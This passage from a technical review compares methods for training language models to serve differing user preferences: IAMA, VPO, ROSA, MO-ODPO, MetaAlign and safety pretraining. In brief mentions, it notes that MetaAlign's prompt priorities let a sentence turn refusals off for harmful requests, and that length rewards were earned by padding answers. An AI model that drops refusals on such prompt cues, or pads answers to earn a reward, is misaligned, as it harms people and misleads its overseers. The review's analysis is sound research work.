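With a KL divergence of 0.1 nats per response, the trained model could differ from the starting model only about half as much as best-of-2 sampling does, which is 0.19 nats. Even so, a kind of response that the starting model writes 1% of the time could become about 8% of the trained model's output, raising the chance of finding at least one among four samples from 4% to 28%. With 10 nats, the penalty would hardly limit such a change, since going from 1% to 100% requires only 4.6 nats.

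Under either reading, IAMA and the baseline had the same target, so the comparison between them is still informative. But if the target is per token, a model that writes longer responses can move further in total (20 nats for 200 tokens, compared with 10 for 100). If IAMA models wrote longer answers than the baseline models, part of their advantage could come from that larger allowance. Anyone reproducing the experiment would have to check which reading is correct in the code, which Takakura and colleagues provide in the supplementary material.

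### Where the gain comes from

Takakura and colleagues attribute the better front to the diversity of the IAMA models, whose responses cover different trade-offs between the two criteria. The length test shows such a spread directly. For helpfulness and harmlessness, the evidence is less direct, because the reported scores are averages, which can rise for reasons other than diversity.

Alternatively, the models may have benefited simply from being trained for selection, whatever the number of criteria. At w = 1, the objective is just best-of-4 on helpfulness, so there is no conflict between criteria. Balashankar and colleagues had already found that this kind of training beats ordinary training on a single reward. The same benefit could improve the whole front, even if the models never learned to write different responses for different users.

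Takakura and colleagues compare IAMA only with ordinary training on the weighted sum of the rewards. A third set of models, trained for best-of-4 on that sum, could separate the two explanations. Their training would prepare them for selection but would not encourage them to specialise. If IAMA still did better than these models when each user selects on one criterion, the spread between criteria would be the likely cause.

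The training rewards and the judges both come from the Qwen family, so they may share mistakes, as in InfAlign's evaluation. This is a bigger problem for best-of-4 than for single responses, because choosing the highest score favours responses that were mistakenly scored too high. Takakura and colleagues don't specify whether the small or the large reward models chose among the four responses in the evaluation. If the large ones did, the same models both selected and judged the responses, and the results would overstate what a deployed system with a small reward model could achieve. The researchers used no human raters, citing the cost.

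### Untested parts of the framework

IAMA allows a different decoding method for each criterion, but both experiments used the same kind of method for the two rewards in a run. Soft best-of-N appears only in the length test. Mixing methods, such as best-of-16 for one criterion and mild soft best-of-N for the other, would test the framework's generality, because the two recomputed rewards could then differ greatly in scale and one might outweigh the other.

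Takakura and colleagues also report language model results only for weighted sums, not for the minimum or the smooth minimum, and no run had more than two rewards. If a model splits its output evenly among ten mutually exclusive preferences, four draws include a response of the right kind 34% of the time, down from 94% with two preferences. Real preferences overlap, so the decline should be gentler, but we can't estimate its size from an experiment with two criteria.

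Every criterion in the evaluation was also used in training, so the experiments can't show whether an IAMA model serves a new preference better than an ordinary model does, although readers might hope so from the comparison with meta-learning. The length test gives reason for caution, because a model that has learned to write either about 50 or about 150 tokens has become worse for a user who wants 100, especially if its responses cluster tightly around those two lengths.

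In their summary for general readers, Takakura and colleagues write that the method allows one model to adapt to many needs "without maintaining separate models for each preference". But no experiment compares IAMA with separate models each trained for one criterion, with a merged model that averages their weights, or with models that take the preference as an input. Ordinary training on a weighted sum is the weakest of these alternatives when users' preferences differ, because it fixes one balance between the criteria in advance.

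According to the conference abstract, the method also has "minimal computational overhead at inference time". Best-of-4 still takes four generations and four reward model passes per prompt, however the developer trained the base model. IAMA saves computation only if it reaches a given quality with fewer draws. The paper doesn't report how many draws an ordinarily trained model would need to match an IAMA model with 4. The saving would be modest if that number were 6 and large if it were 60.

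## Training a model to write several differing answers at once

When a model draws responses independently, it can't adjust one to avoid repeating another. If it is equally likely to give each of three kinds of response, three draws include all three kinds only 22% of the time. A model that writes three answers one after another in a single pass can avoid repeats, because the earlier answers are part of the text it is continuing. In *Vector Policy Optimization*, Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026) train models to write sets of answers this way, with different answers doing well on different criteria. Their method, VPO, keeps each answer's scores as a list of numbers (a vector) instead of adding them up.

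Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) introduced this format in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*. They asked a model for several distinct answers in one response and rewarded it for the number of correct ones. The answers share one passage of reasoning, which saves text. On medical diagnosis cases, three diagnoses took 677 tokens, compared with 1,191 for three separate responses from a model trained to give one. On basic Python problems, the figures were 235 and 512. Compared with single-answer training, the first answer was less accurate for diagnoses (42% against 50%) but more accurate for Python (49% against 29%).

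This reward gives the model no reason to make its answers differ in quality or approach, beyond avoiding duplicates. VPO changes the reward so that the model has a reason to do this.

### A reward for the whole set

For each training prompt, the model writes eight chains of m = 3 answers. VPO then computes one reward per chain:

1. Score each answer y on all d criteria, which gives a vector r(y).
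2. Draw 100 random weightings w. Each is a list of d non-negative numbers that sum to one, and every such list is equally likely.
3. For each weighting, find the highest weighted score among the three answers.
4. Average these 100 highest scores.

The result estimates

R(S) = E_w[ max w · r(y) ], with the maximum over the answers y in the set S

where w · r(y) is the weighted sum of the answer's scores. GRPO compares the eight chains and makes every token of the better ones more likely. The 100 weightings are the same for all eight, so no chain gains from a lucky draw.

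In the earlier example of averaged rewards, response A scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, B scores the reverse, and the bland response C scores 0.6 on both. With two criteria, a weighting is a single number t between 0 and 1, where helpfulness has weight t and harmlessness has weight 1 − t. The weighted score is then t for A, 1 − t for B, and always 0.6 for C.

| Answers in the chain | R(S) |
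|---|---|
| A, A, A | 0.50 |
| C, C, C | 0.60 |
| A, A, C | 0.68 |
| A, A, B | 0.75 |
| A, B, C | 0.76 |

In the last row, A wins when t is above 0.6, B when t is below 0.4, and C in between. A and B each contribute 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and C contributes 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Training on the average of the two scores would favour three copies of C, while VPO favours one answer of each kind.

The reward of a chain depends only on that chain, so the expected reward is linear in the distribution over chains, and ordinary GRPO can maximise it without the recomputed reward that the IAMA objective needs. For the same reason, a model that writes the same chain every time can be optimal. Drawing more chains from such a model would add no variety, because its answers differ only within the chain.

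Because each chain receives a single reward, a poor answer gains probability whenever the other two are good enough to lift the chain's reward above the group's average. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues suggest giving each answer credit for the weightings under which it scores highest, but they did not test this.

### Which answers belong in the best set

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues call a response *supported* if it is the single best one for some range of weightings. All three responses above are supported. Their Proposition 1 describes the sets that maximise R(S), treating responses with identical scores as one response:

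- If m is at least the number of supported responses, every optimal set contains all of them. Whatever the weighting, the set then includes a best response.
- If m is smaller, every optimal set has m different responses, and at least one optimal set consists only of supported ones. Allowing one more answer always raises the best achievable R(S).

The main step of the proof is that adding a missing supported response to a set raises the maximum for every weighting in that response's range. A weighting in this range has a positive probability of being drawn, so the average also rises.

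A response can be on the Pareto front without being supported. Suppose C scored 0.49 on both criteria instead of 0.6. Neither A nor B would dominate it, but under every weighting, one of them would score at least 0.5, which is more than C's 0.49. VPO would therefore never need C, although a user who judges a response by its lower score would much prefer C to A or B. The same is true of any method that scores responses only by weighted sums.

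The proposition concerns the best possible sets and does not guarantee that training finds them. It also does not cover differences that the rewards do not measure, such as opposite political viewpoints in two answers with the same scores.

### Results on four tasks

The main tests use tasks whose rewards split naturally into parts:

- **MuSiQue:** The model answers a question from 20 paragraphs. It gets four scores for citing the right paragraphs and one for the answer.
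- **Maze:** The model plans a route through a 9 × 9 grid. It gets scores for reaching the exit, collecting gold, collecting diamonds and avoiding lava. The step limit rules out visiting both the gold corner and the diamond corner.
- **EUREQA:** The model identifies five hidden entities in a chain of clues, with one score for each.
- **ToolRL:** The model writes calls to software tools. It gets scores for the format, the tool names, the argument names and the argument values.

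The models were versions of Qwen3 with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives best@30, the average highest score among 30 answers. The test scores answers with one fixed weighting per task, the same one that GRPO used in training.

| Model | MuSiQue | Maze | EUREQA | ToolRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, asked for one answer | 0.423 | 0.714 | 0.153 | 0.123 |
| Untrained, asked for three | 0.506 | 0.334 | 0.140 | 0.116 |
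| GRPO | 0.728 | 0.432 | 0.236 | 0.925 |
| GRPO with random weightings | 0.728 | 0.432 | 0.237 | 0.907 |
| Max@k training | 0.802 | 0.577 | 0.237 | 0.954 |
| Three answers, fixed weighting | 0.633 | 0.436 | 0.267 | 0.905 |
| VPO | 0.832 | 0.593 | 0.279 | 0.952 |

VPO beats GRPO on every task, even though GRPO was trained on the exact weighting used in the test. VPO leads max@k training by much less on MuSiQue and Maze, and the two are level on ToolRL. On EUREQA, VPO leads both other methods by about 0.04. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues trained each method only once per task, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 may be due to chance.

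In the Maze column, the untrained model beat every trained one when each had 30 draws. GRPO scored 0.432 with either 3 draws or 30, because it wrote almost the same route each time. VPO lost much less variety, but the untrained model caught up with it by ten draws (0.596 against 0.591). This kind of training may not be worth doing where extra draws take little compute and a program can score them exactly. On the other three tasks, the untrained models were far behind.

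On MuSiQue, VPO's advantage comes from answers that are both different and good. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues counted an answer as competent if it earned at least half the maximum score. In 30 answers, VPO produced an average of 2.44 competent answers with different score vectors, compared with 1.09 for GRPO and 0.88 for the untrained model. GRPO still scored lower than VPO when sampled at a higher temperature, which makes its token choices more random. Its highest score at any temperature was 0.788, below VPO's lowest of 0.847.

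### Which part of the method helps

Random weightings alone did not help. When a response contains only one answer, that answer's average reward across the weightings is just its score under equal weights, and there is no second answer to cover a different preference.

VPO also trains on more scored answers, since its eight chains contain 24 answers. To test whether this explains its lead, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues gave GRPO 24 responses per MuSiQue prompt instead of eight. GRPO's best@3 rose from 0.741 to 0.763, still below VPO's 0.779 in the same experiment. They did not repeat the test for max@k training, which was the strongest rival on MuSiQue and also used eight responses, so part of VPO's lead over it could come from the extra answers.

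Writing three answers under a fixed weighting did much worse than VPO on MuSiQue and Maze. But on EUREQA, most of the gain came from the three-answer format. The remaining difference of 0.012 is smaller than VPO's standard deviation on this task, which was about 0.017 in a separate experiment.

Unlike VPO, this baseline uses a fixed weighting and adds up the scores of the three answers instead of taking the highest. A risky answer that fails lowers the sum but doesn't affect the maximum. The paper does not include a chain trained on the maximum under a fixed weighting, which would show how much the random weightings contribute.

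The number of weightings hardly matters once there are a few. Separate runs on MuSiQue reached 0.688 with one weighting per prompt, 0.864 with four and 0.860 with 100. Extra weightings add almost no computation, because each answer only has to be scored once.

Another alternative is to put the desired weighting in the prompt and train the model to follow it. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tried this on Maze, and it failed. The model scored 0.205 with three draws and with six, whether the prompt contained the test weighting or a random one. It had learned to ignore the weighting and write the same kind of route each time. However, it did worse than both plain GRPO and the untrained model, which suggests that this run went wrong, so the result is only weak evidence against the general idea. Each of the 1,000 training mazes also kept a single weighting throughout training, so the model never saw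 the same maze with two different weightings.

### Code and evolutionary search

For a programming problem, each test case can serve as a criterion. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model using up to 32 test cases per problem as criteria, and evaluated it on 279 newer problems from LiveCodeBench. GRPO solved more problems with a single attempt, but VPO overtook it as the number of attempts grew.

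They then used both models in OpenEvolve, an open-source program that repeatedly prompts a model to improve earlier solutions, which it shows along with their scores. They tested 32 problems that neither model had fully solved in 30 attempts. Over 200 rounds, with about 600 candidate programs per problem, VPO kept finding new solutions while GRPO levelled off early. A program that passes an unusual subset of the tests can be a useful starting point for the next round, which may explain why variety helped more here than in plain best-of-N.

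The researchers took the 50 hardest problems and excluded those for which one of the runs did not finish, which left 32. The comparison also lacks a model trained for max@k, so it can't separate the benefit of a reward vector from the benefit of training for selection in general.

### When the criteria nearly coincide

VPO showed no advantage in the one test with preference scores. The prompts came from UltraFeedback. A reward model called ArmoRM rated each response on overall quality, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the test used the overall score.

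| Model | One draw | 10 draws | 50 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.700 | 0.730 | 0.741 |
| GRPO | 0.741 | 0.768 | 0.779 |
| Three answers, fixed weighting | 0.730 | 0.770 | 0.780 |
| VPO | 0.700 | 0.763 | 0.776 |

With one draw, VPO was no better than the untrained model. With more draws, it came close to GRPO but did not pass it. VPO's disadvantage with one draw is not specific to this dataset, since GRPO also led on MuSiQue, 0.735 to 0.663. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues accept this as a tradeoff in a method meant for systems that search.

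They attribute the lack of gain to the strong correlation between the five scores, which averaged 0.95 between pairs of scores among VPO's responses. If all the scores were identical, every weighting would rank the answers the same way, so the same answer would always be best and VPO would become ordinary training for the best of three. The ToolRL results partly fit this explanation, since the average correlation there was 0.86 and VPO did no better than max@k training.

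However, a high correlation is only a rough warning sign. The researchers calculated it over all prompts together, so it can be high merely because some prompts are easier than others. VPO depends on whether the criteria disagree about which response to the *same* prompt is best. A developer can check this before training by sampling several responses to each prompt and comparing their rankings under each criterion.

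Five ratings of general quality from one reward model represent conflicting preferences poorly. Bai and colleagues showed in experiments that ranking responses by helpfulness often gives the opposite order to ranking them by harmlessness. VPO might do much better with those two criteria, but Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues did not test it on them.

They aim for the highest score under one fixed weighting that the developer already knows, rather than trying to serve users who want different things. They use the other weightings to explore during training. This can keep an answer that scores poorly under the fixed weighting long enough for it to improve, whereas GRPO would discard it early.

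On MuSiQue, they also averaged best@3 over random weightings of the criteria, which resembles serving users with a wide range of preferences. Of the measures reported, this is the closest to VPO's own training objective. VPO scored 0.856 and plain GRPO scored 0.830. A variant of GRPO that puts the criteria on a common scale, trained with three times the responses, reached 0.850, so VPO's lead over it was small.

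VPO's format could still be convenient for such users. Takakura and colleagues point out that a provider doesn't need to know users' preferences if the users pick the best response themselves, and a chain of three deliberately different answers would give them distinct options to pick from.

### Independent draws with random rewards

ROSA (Randomized Objectives, Set Actions), which GX-Chen and colleagues developed for uncertain rewards, uses nearly the same objective as VPO but draws its responses independently. They show that VPO's reward is a special case of theirs, where the random reward function is a random weighting of fixed criteria. In practice, the two methods differ in how the model generates the set of responses and how they assign credit.

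ROSA credits individual responses, as max@k training does, but separately for each reward function. It works with ordinary prompts and can generate all the responses in parallel. VPO needs a model that reliably follows the multi-answer format, and its outputs get longer as the number of answers grows, but later answers can avoid repeating what earlier ones covered. GX-Chen and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether current models benefit from this. The VPO experiments don't settle the question, because they include no baseline that samples answers independently and rewards the best one under each random weighting.

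In one ROSA experiment, a small model writes numbers after a prompt and is trained on two opposing rewards. The first is +1 if the numbers all have the same parity (odd or even) as the last number in the prompt, and −1 if they all have the opposite parity. The second is the first with its sign reversed. The two rewards always average zero, so the model learned nothing from standard training. With ROSA, it learned to write both kinds of answer, each about half the time.

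A second experiment resembles IAMA's test of response length. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on MATH with four rewards, each for correct answers in a different length range. Standard training produced mostly answers of 400 to 1,600 characters. ROSA produced answers in all four ranges and solved as many problems as standard training did. However, their published examples show that padding can earn such rewards. For one simple exercise, the short solution has 196 characters and the long one has 4,245, most of which repeat the same steps or praise the usefulness of complex numbers.

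When some preferences are more common than others, the number of draws used in training decides who is served. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimal policy for the case where each reward function favours one response and gives all others zero. If reward function i has probability αᵢ, its response should have probability

pᵢ = 1 − (k − 1) · αᵢ^(−1/(n−1)) / Σⱼ αⱼ^(−1/(n−1))

where n is the number of draws. The sum runs over the k most common preferences, and k is the largest number for which every pᵢ is positive. The remaining preferences get nothing.

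Suppose that 60%, 30% and 10% of users each want a different response. With n = 2, the formula gives the first two responses probabilities of 67% and 33%, and the model never writes the third. With n = 4, the probabilities are 51%, 38% and 11%, and the smallest group gets its response in at least one of the four draws 37% of the time. The earlier advice to train with few draws assumed that all preferences were equally common. When they aren't, training with too few draws can produce a model that never writes the response a minority wants.

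### Taking the best sample for each criterion

Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, apply a closely related objective to image models. For k independent images x₁ to x_k, they maximise the average of

Σ_d w_d · max( r_d(x₁), …, r_d(x_k) )

minus a KL penalty, where r_d is the score on criterion d and w_d its fixed weight. This is the IAMA objective for the case of best-of-k on every criterion and a weighted sum. With equal weights, it is also VPO's reward, up to a constant factor, if each random weighting puts all its weight on a single criterion.

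Under that restriction, C in the earlier example adds nothing to a set containing A and B, because the set already has a perfect score on both criteria. But a user who cares equally about the two criteria would get 0.5 from either A or B and 0.6 from C. VPO gives C some value because it also considers weightings that mix the two criteria.

The objective also has to take the best image for each criterion before summing over the criteria, because the reverse order would make it useless when the criteria exclude each other. Onoda and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on seven colour scores that add up to one for every image, so their sum doesn't distinguish between images. They multiplied each score by a measure of image quality to keep the pictures from deteriorating. Among 12 images per prompt, the best score for each colour averaged 0.236 before training, 0.227 after GRPO and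 0.370 with their method.

They mainly apply their method to widening the range of people shown in pictures of occupations. They used five categories of perceived race as criteria and measured balance on a scale from 0 (all images in one category) to 1 (equal shares). According to a classifier not used in training, balance rose from 0.49 to 0.77 with their method, while GRPO reached 0.52. Measures of image quality did not fall.

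Balance over all prompts is easier to achieve than variety for each prompt. All five categories appeared in only 19% of the 16-image batches, up from 9% before training, while a perfectly even generator would include all five in 86% of batches. The total can look balanced if pictures of one occupation mostly show one category and pictures of another mostly show a different one, but a user who asks for either occupation still sees little variety.

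Unlike non-linear GRPO, Onoda and colleagues' method divides the credit on each criterion by its standard deviation within the group before summing across criteria, so a reward with a wide numerical range cannot dominate the others. However, their estimator needs more than k images per prompt, which non-linear GRPO does not. They found that k = 5, one draw per category, was enough. With larger k, the score used in training kept rising, but the scores from the two independent evaluators levelled off.

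Onoda and colleagues state that their method can rebalance existing kinds of image but cannot create a kind that the starting model never generates.

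## Models trained to take the preference as an input

Best-of-N uses the user's preference only after the model has written several answers. If the user can state the preference beforehand, a model can use it while writing, and one answer may be enough. In the earlier example with an 80/20 split between users, even the best model for best-of-4 sometimes failed to produce the response a user wanted. A model given the user's choice in the prompt could produce the right response for every user on the first try.

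Such a model is a policy π(y | x, w), where w is the preference. If w is a list of weights on the criteria, training maximises

E_w[ E[ w · r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(· | x, w) ‖ π_ref(· | x) ) ]

where the outer average runs over randomly drawn weights and the inner one over the model's responses to x and w. Each w has its own best distribution, which is the tilted distribution with w · r as the reward. The narrowing that hurts a model trained on one average therefore does less damage here. Take again the responses that score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6) for helpfulness and harmlessness. At w = (0.8, 0.2) and β = 0.01, the helpful response becomes about 500 million times as likely as the bland one, which is what this user wants. The difficulty is getting one network to represent all these distributions and switch between them when w changes.

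### Weights that blend the parameters

In *Conditional Language Policy*, Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024) feed the weights into the network's parameters. For some part of the network, they keep one copy of the parameters per reward, θ₁ to θ_m, and run the model with the blend

w₁θ₁ + … + w_mθ_m

Each training step draws a prompt and a random weighting, blends the copies, generates a response, and updates all the parameters according to the weighted reward. It also draws a random strength for the KL penalty, so a user can later choose both the balance between rewards and how far the model moves from its starting point.

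The researchers trained summarisation models, mostly with 220 million parameters, on three rewards. Two favoured long, detailed summaries, and the third, for factuality, favoured short ones. They compared their method with prompting, which writes the reward weights into the input, and with Rewarded Soups, which trains a separate model for each reward and blends the parameters only after training. Their method and prompting, which both trained on random weightings, mostly dominated Rewarded Soups. But when the reward weights changed, the prompted model's results bunched together, while the results of the researchers' own model spread evenly along the Pareto front.

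Copying only the attention layers worked nearly as well as copying the whole network, with 20% of the extra memory. Copying only the final layer gave much weaker control. Rewarded Soups did best when all the weight was on one reward, as expected, because it is then a model trained for that reward. The blended model did better at the weightings in between.

### Weights written into the prompt

Text in the prompt needs no extra parameters, so it would be the more convenient method if models responded to it reliably. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, made it work much better by changing the training algorithm. Their method, MO-ODPO, repeats these steps:

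1. Draw random weights that sum to one, rounded to one decimal place.
2. Put them in front of the prompt, as a line giving the name and weight of each criterion.
3. Sample two responses from the current model and score each on every criterion.
4. Label the response with the higher weighted score y⁺ and the other y⁻.
5. Update the model with the DPO loss.

With x′ for the prompt including the weights, this loss is

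−log σ( β log[ π(y⁺ | x′) / π_ref(y⁺ | x′) ] − β log[ π(y⁻ | x′) / π_ref(y⁻ | x′) ] )

It falls as the model makes the preferred response more likely, and the other less likely, than the reference model does.

The same two responses can get opposite labels when the weights on the criteria change. Suppose the first response scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, and the second scores 0.4 and 0.8. If helpfulness has a weight of 0.8 and harmlessness 0.2, the first response is preferred, with a weighted score of 0.76 against 0.48. If the weights are 0.3 and 0.7, the second is preferred, with 0.68 against 0.41. A model that ignores the weights cannot fit both labels.

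Rounding the weights leaves 11 possible weightings for two criteria, 66 for three and 1,001 for five, so each weighting appears rarely in training when there are many criteria. Drawing all weightings equally often worked best for helpfulness and harmlessness, but favouring lopsided ones worked better for summaries.

Gupta and colleagues tested two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts. Across the 11 weightings, MO-ODPO's results were evenly spaced along the front and dominated those of every other method except a soup of models trained separately with the same DPO algorithm. The soup reached higher scores on each single reward but gave worse trade-offs between the two, because each of its component models did poorly on the reward it wasn't trained on. All methods had similar training budgets.

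One baseline used the same model and prompt format as MO-ODPO but was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and it was harder to steer. This suggests that the weak control Wang and colleagues saw with prompting came at least partly from the algorithm, rather than from writing weights as text. The weight-conditioned model that collapsed on the Maze task also used reinforcement learning. MO-ODPO's front calls for some caution because the reward models that guided its training also scored the test responses. However, a separate language model acting as judge preferred MO-ODPO's responses to those of each baseline.

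Like VPO, MO-ODPO can miss balanced responses because it ranks responses by weighted sums. This ranking also makes the effect of requesting 70% helpfulness depend on how the developer scaled the rewards.

### Preferences in plain words

Most people would rather describe what they want than assign weights. In *MetaAlign*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) added two text fields to the prompt, one for the preferences of the company that provides the model and one for the user's. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on 38,900 examples covering more than 12,000 preferences.

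In 14,400 of the examples, the request is harmful. Each of the two fields can prioritise safety, prioritise helpfulness or state no priority, which gives nine combinations. The researchers had a harmful and a harmless answer to every request, and chose between them using a fixed table that lists the right behaviour when the fields conflict. They repeated 800 of the requests under all nine combinations, so that only the stated priorities could explain the difference between the answers. They also added random priorities to harmless requests, to keep the model from refusing those whenever the word "safety" appeared.

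Another 12,000 examples contain answers to debate questions, written for invented people whose occupation, age and hobbies appear in the user field. A further 2,500 debate questions have no user description, and their answers are meant to cover many views.

The table shows the results for the 13-billion-parameter model. For harmful requests, the score measures how useful the answer was from 1 to 5, so it should be high when the prompt puts helpfulness first and low when it puts safety first. For harmless requests, the score is the percentage of answers that a judge preferred to those of an older OpenAI model.

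| Training data | Harmful, helpfulness first | Harmful, safety first | Harmless, helpfulness first | Harmless, safety first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful answers only | 2.72 | 2.14 | 80.5 | 74.2 |
| Helpful answers and refusals | 1.03 | 1.01 | 66.3 | 54.0 |
| MetaAlign examples | 3.94 | 1.31 | 80.0 | 77.6 |
| MetaAlign examples, then DPO | 4.69 | 1.04 | 82.5 | 79.4 |

The model with ordinary safety training refused harmful requests whatever the prompt asked for. Its training data never made the answer depend on a stated priority. MetaAlign's training data did, and the behaviour of the model trained on it changed almost completely with the wording of the prompt. The steering worked, but it also means that a sentence in the prompt can turn refusals off.

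On debate questions with users or topics absent from training, the model's answers fitted the user's background better than those of a model trained only on helpful answers (4.98 against 4.37 out of 5). GPT-4 both wrote the training answers and graded the test answers, so part of the gain may come from matching GPT-4's style.

### Labels in the pretraining data

All of these methods add steering after pretraining. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) adds it during pretraining. A reward model scores each sentence or line of the training documents, and a marker before each one labels it as good or bad. The model still learns from bad text, but associates it with the "bad" marker. To generate text, the software starts with the "good" marker and sets the probability of the "bad" marker to zero (*Aligning language models with human preferences*,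 2024).

Korbak and colleagues compared five pretraining objectives for avoiding toxic language, personal information and badly formatted code. None of the other four beat training on labelled text on both alignment and general ability. Using feedback throughout pretraining also satisfied the preferences much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) reuse such a label in a more elaborate decoding method. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens. They inserted a warning tag at random positions in harmful passages, amounting to 5% of the passages' length, and never in safe text. The probability the model gives to the tag coming next can therefore be used to detect harmful text.

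The decoding method, Safe Beam Search, keeps several partial responses at once. At each step, it extends them all, discards the half with the highest probability of the tag, and keeps the most likely of the others. Like IAMA, this approach designs the training for a particular decoding method, but it needs no separate reward model. It takes more computation than sampling a single response because it extends several in parallel.

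The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests after safety training and then fine-tuning on school mathematics. The fine-tuning has nothing to do with safety, but it nearly quadrupled the compliance rate of a conventionally pretrained model.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Web text, with harmful passages rewritten to explain the harm | 33.6% |
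| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education texts | 20.0% |
| All of these, plus warning tags and Safe Beam Search | about 8% |

Removing harmful text made the model less safe, probably because the model never learned how to respond to such material. Adding the tags only during fine-tuning, after conventional pretraining, gave a rate of about 30%. The researchers conclude that the tags must be present from pretraining. But the model that reached 8% was also trained on the rewritten passages, refusals and moral education texts, which lowered the rate to 20% without any tags. The comparison therefore exaggerates how much the timing of the tags matters.

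A follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), introduced the same package at the start of pretraining, or after 20% or 60% of it, with only safe text before that point. The best starting point depended on the decoding method. With ordinary sampling, the later starts generally gave the safest models. With Safe Beam Search, starting at 0% was best, perhaps because the search relies on a precise link between the tag and harmful content, which longer exposure strengthens. Under attack by automatically optimised prompts, however, Safe Beam Search resisted better with the later starts.

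Labelled pretraining suits a criterion that rarely changes, because the developer has to choose it before the most expensive stage of training and label an enormous amount of text. Adding another criterion later means training again.

### How one-sided training erodes steering

A model that can follow different preferences may lose this ability in later training. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested this with 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each question has two reasonable answers, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving it open, that express opposite cultural values. The questions cover six pairs of values. For each pair, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each side (12 runs per model) and tested each copy on questions it had not seen.

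They measured which side the model chose when the prompt stated no preference, whether it followed an instruction to answer from either side, and whether it could recognise which answer matched a given side. On the last two measures, the model passed a question only if it succeeded for both sides.

Supervised fine-tuning of Llama-3.1 made the trained side the default on 100% of questions. The share of questions on which the model could follow both sides fell from 88% to 0.9%. The loss was just as large on questions about work and family, which the training data left out. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4 showed the same pattern.

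GPT-4.1 mini trained with DPO and a KL penalty coefficient of 2 still followed both sides on more than 80% of questions. With a coefficient of 0.05, it did so on fewer than 25%.

Disagreement among annotators did little to stop the model's default from moving to the majority's side. The researchers trained reward models on data in which 25% of the labels favoured the other side, then used them in reinforcement learning with the weakest penalty. The default moved to the majority's side on 93% of questions, about the same as with unanimous labels (92%). The reward model had learned to score the majority's answer higher on nearly every question, and optimisation then amplified the gap. With a 55/45 split, the default moved on 70% of questions.

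The near-total loss applies to multiple-choice answers. When the models wrote freely, a judge rated their answers on a scale where 7 fully expresses the requested side and 4 is neutral. Training lowered Llama-3.1's average from 6.28 to 5.12 when it was told to take the side it had been trained against, so it could still argue for that side, though less firmly.

### Recovering the lost side

On most questions where Llama-3.1 failed to follow an instruction, it also failed to recognise the matching answer. This suggests that the model could no longer tell what the other side would answer, rather than that it could tell but answered differently. Dierking and colleagues therefore trained the one-sided models briefly on recognition alone, with questions that asked which of two answers fits a stated value. They then repeated the whole procedure with political questions from Pew surveys, where the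 two sides were the majority views of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans.

| Stage | Cultural questions: recognises both sides | Cultural questions: follows both sides | Political questions: recognises both sides | Political questions: follows both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76% | 88% | 13% | 46% |
| After one-sided training | 11% | 0.9% | 33% | 31% |
| After recognition training | 94% | 95% | 64% | 66% |

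Recognition training restored the ability to follow both sides, and the default stayed on the trained side for about 90% of questions in both experiments. A developer could therefore give a model a firm default and still let users override it.

It is less clear why this works. On the political questions, one-sided training made the model better at recognising the two sides but worse at following them, so better recognition doesn't always lead to better steering. The recognition and steering prompts also had similar wording, so some of the recovery could come from practice at a closely related task. Some of the retrained models also had side effects. One of the twelve gave a usable free-form answer only 21% of the time.

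The experiment isolates one cause by pushing a model hard in a single direction, which real post-training seldom does. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of three released models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, on tasks such as predicting a person's next survey answer from their earlier ones. The instruction-tuned version was significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7. On ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning with the same kind of prompt, it was better in 8 of 24 and worse in 2. So instruction tuning made the models worse at adapting to a particular person, without weakening their ability to learn from examples in general.

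### Setting the mix of views directly

Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to control the default. The developer chooses a target q, the share of responses that should express each view, and training maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − c · KL(p ‖ q)

where p is the share of the model's responses that express each view, and c is the price of missing the target. They prove that the optimal shares are

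p*(s) ∝ p₀(s)^(1−a) · q(s)^a, where a = c/(β + c)

and p₀(s) is the share that view s would get without the last term. Within each view, the relative probabilities of the responses stay as ordinary training would have them. If ordinary training gives two views 99% and 1%, the target is an even split and c equals β, the result is 91% and 9%.

A language model judges which view each sampled response expresses. Each of two trials used a reward for one side of a pair of values and a target for another pair. The rewarded side became more dominant in both trials, rising from 43% to 97% in one of them. The other pair moved closer to its target, with the divergence falling from 0.58 to 0.24 nats in one trial and from 1.12 to 0.67 nats in the other.

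They did not test whether this preserves the ability to follow instructions. It also may not help best-of-N much, because the implementation matches the target over all prompts together, which does not guarantee varied responses to any one prompt. Onoda and colleagues' image generator has the same limitation.

### Training on many people's answers

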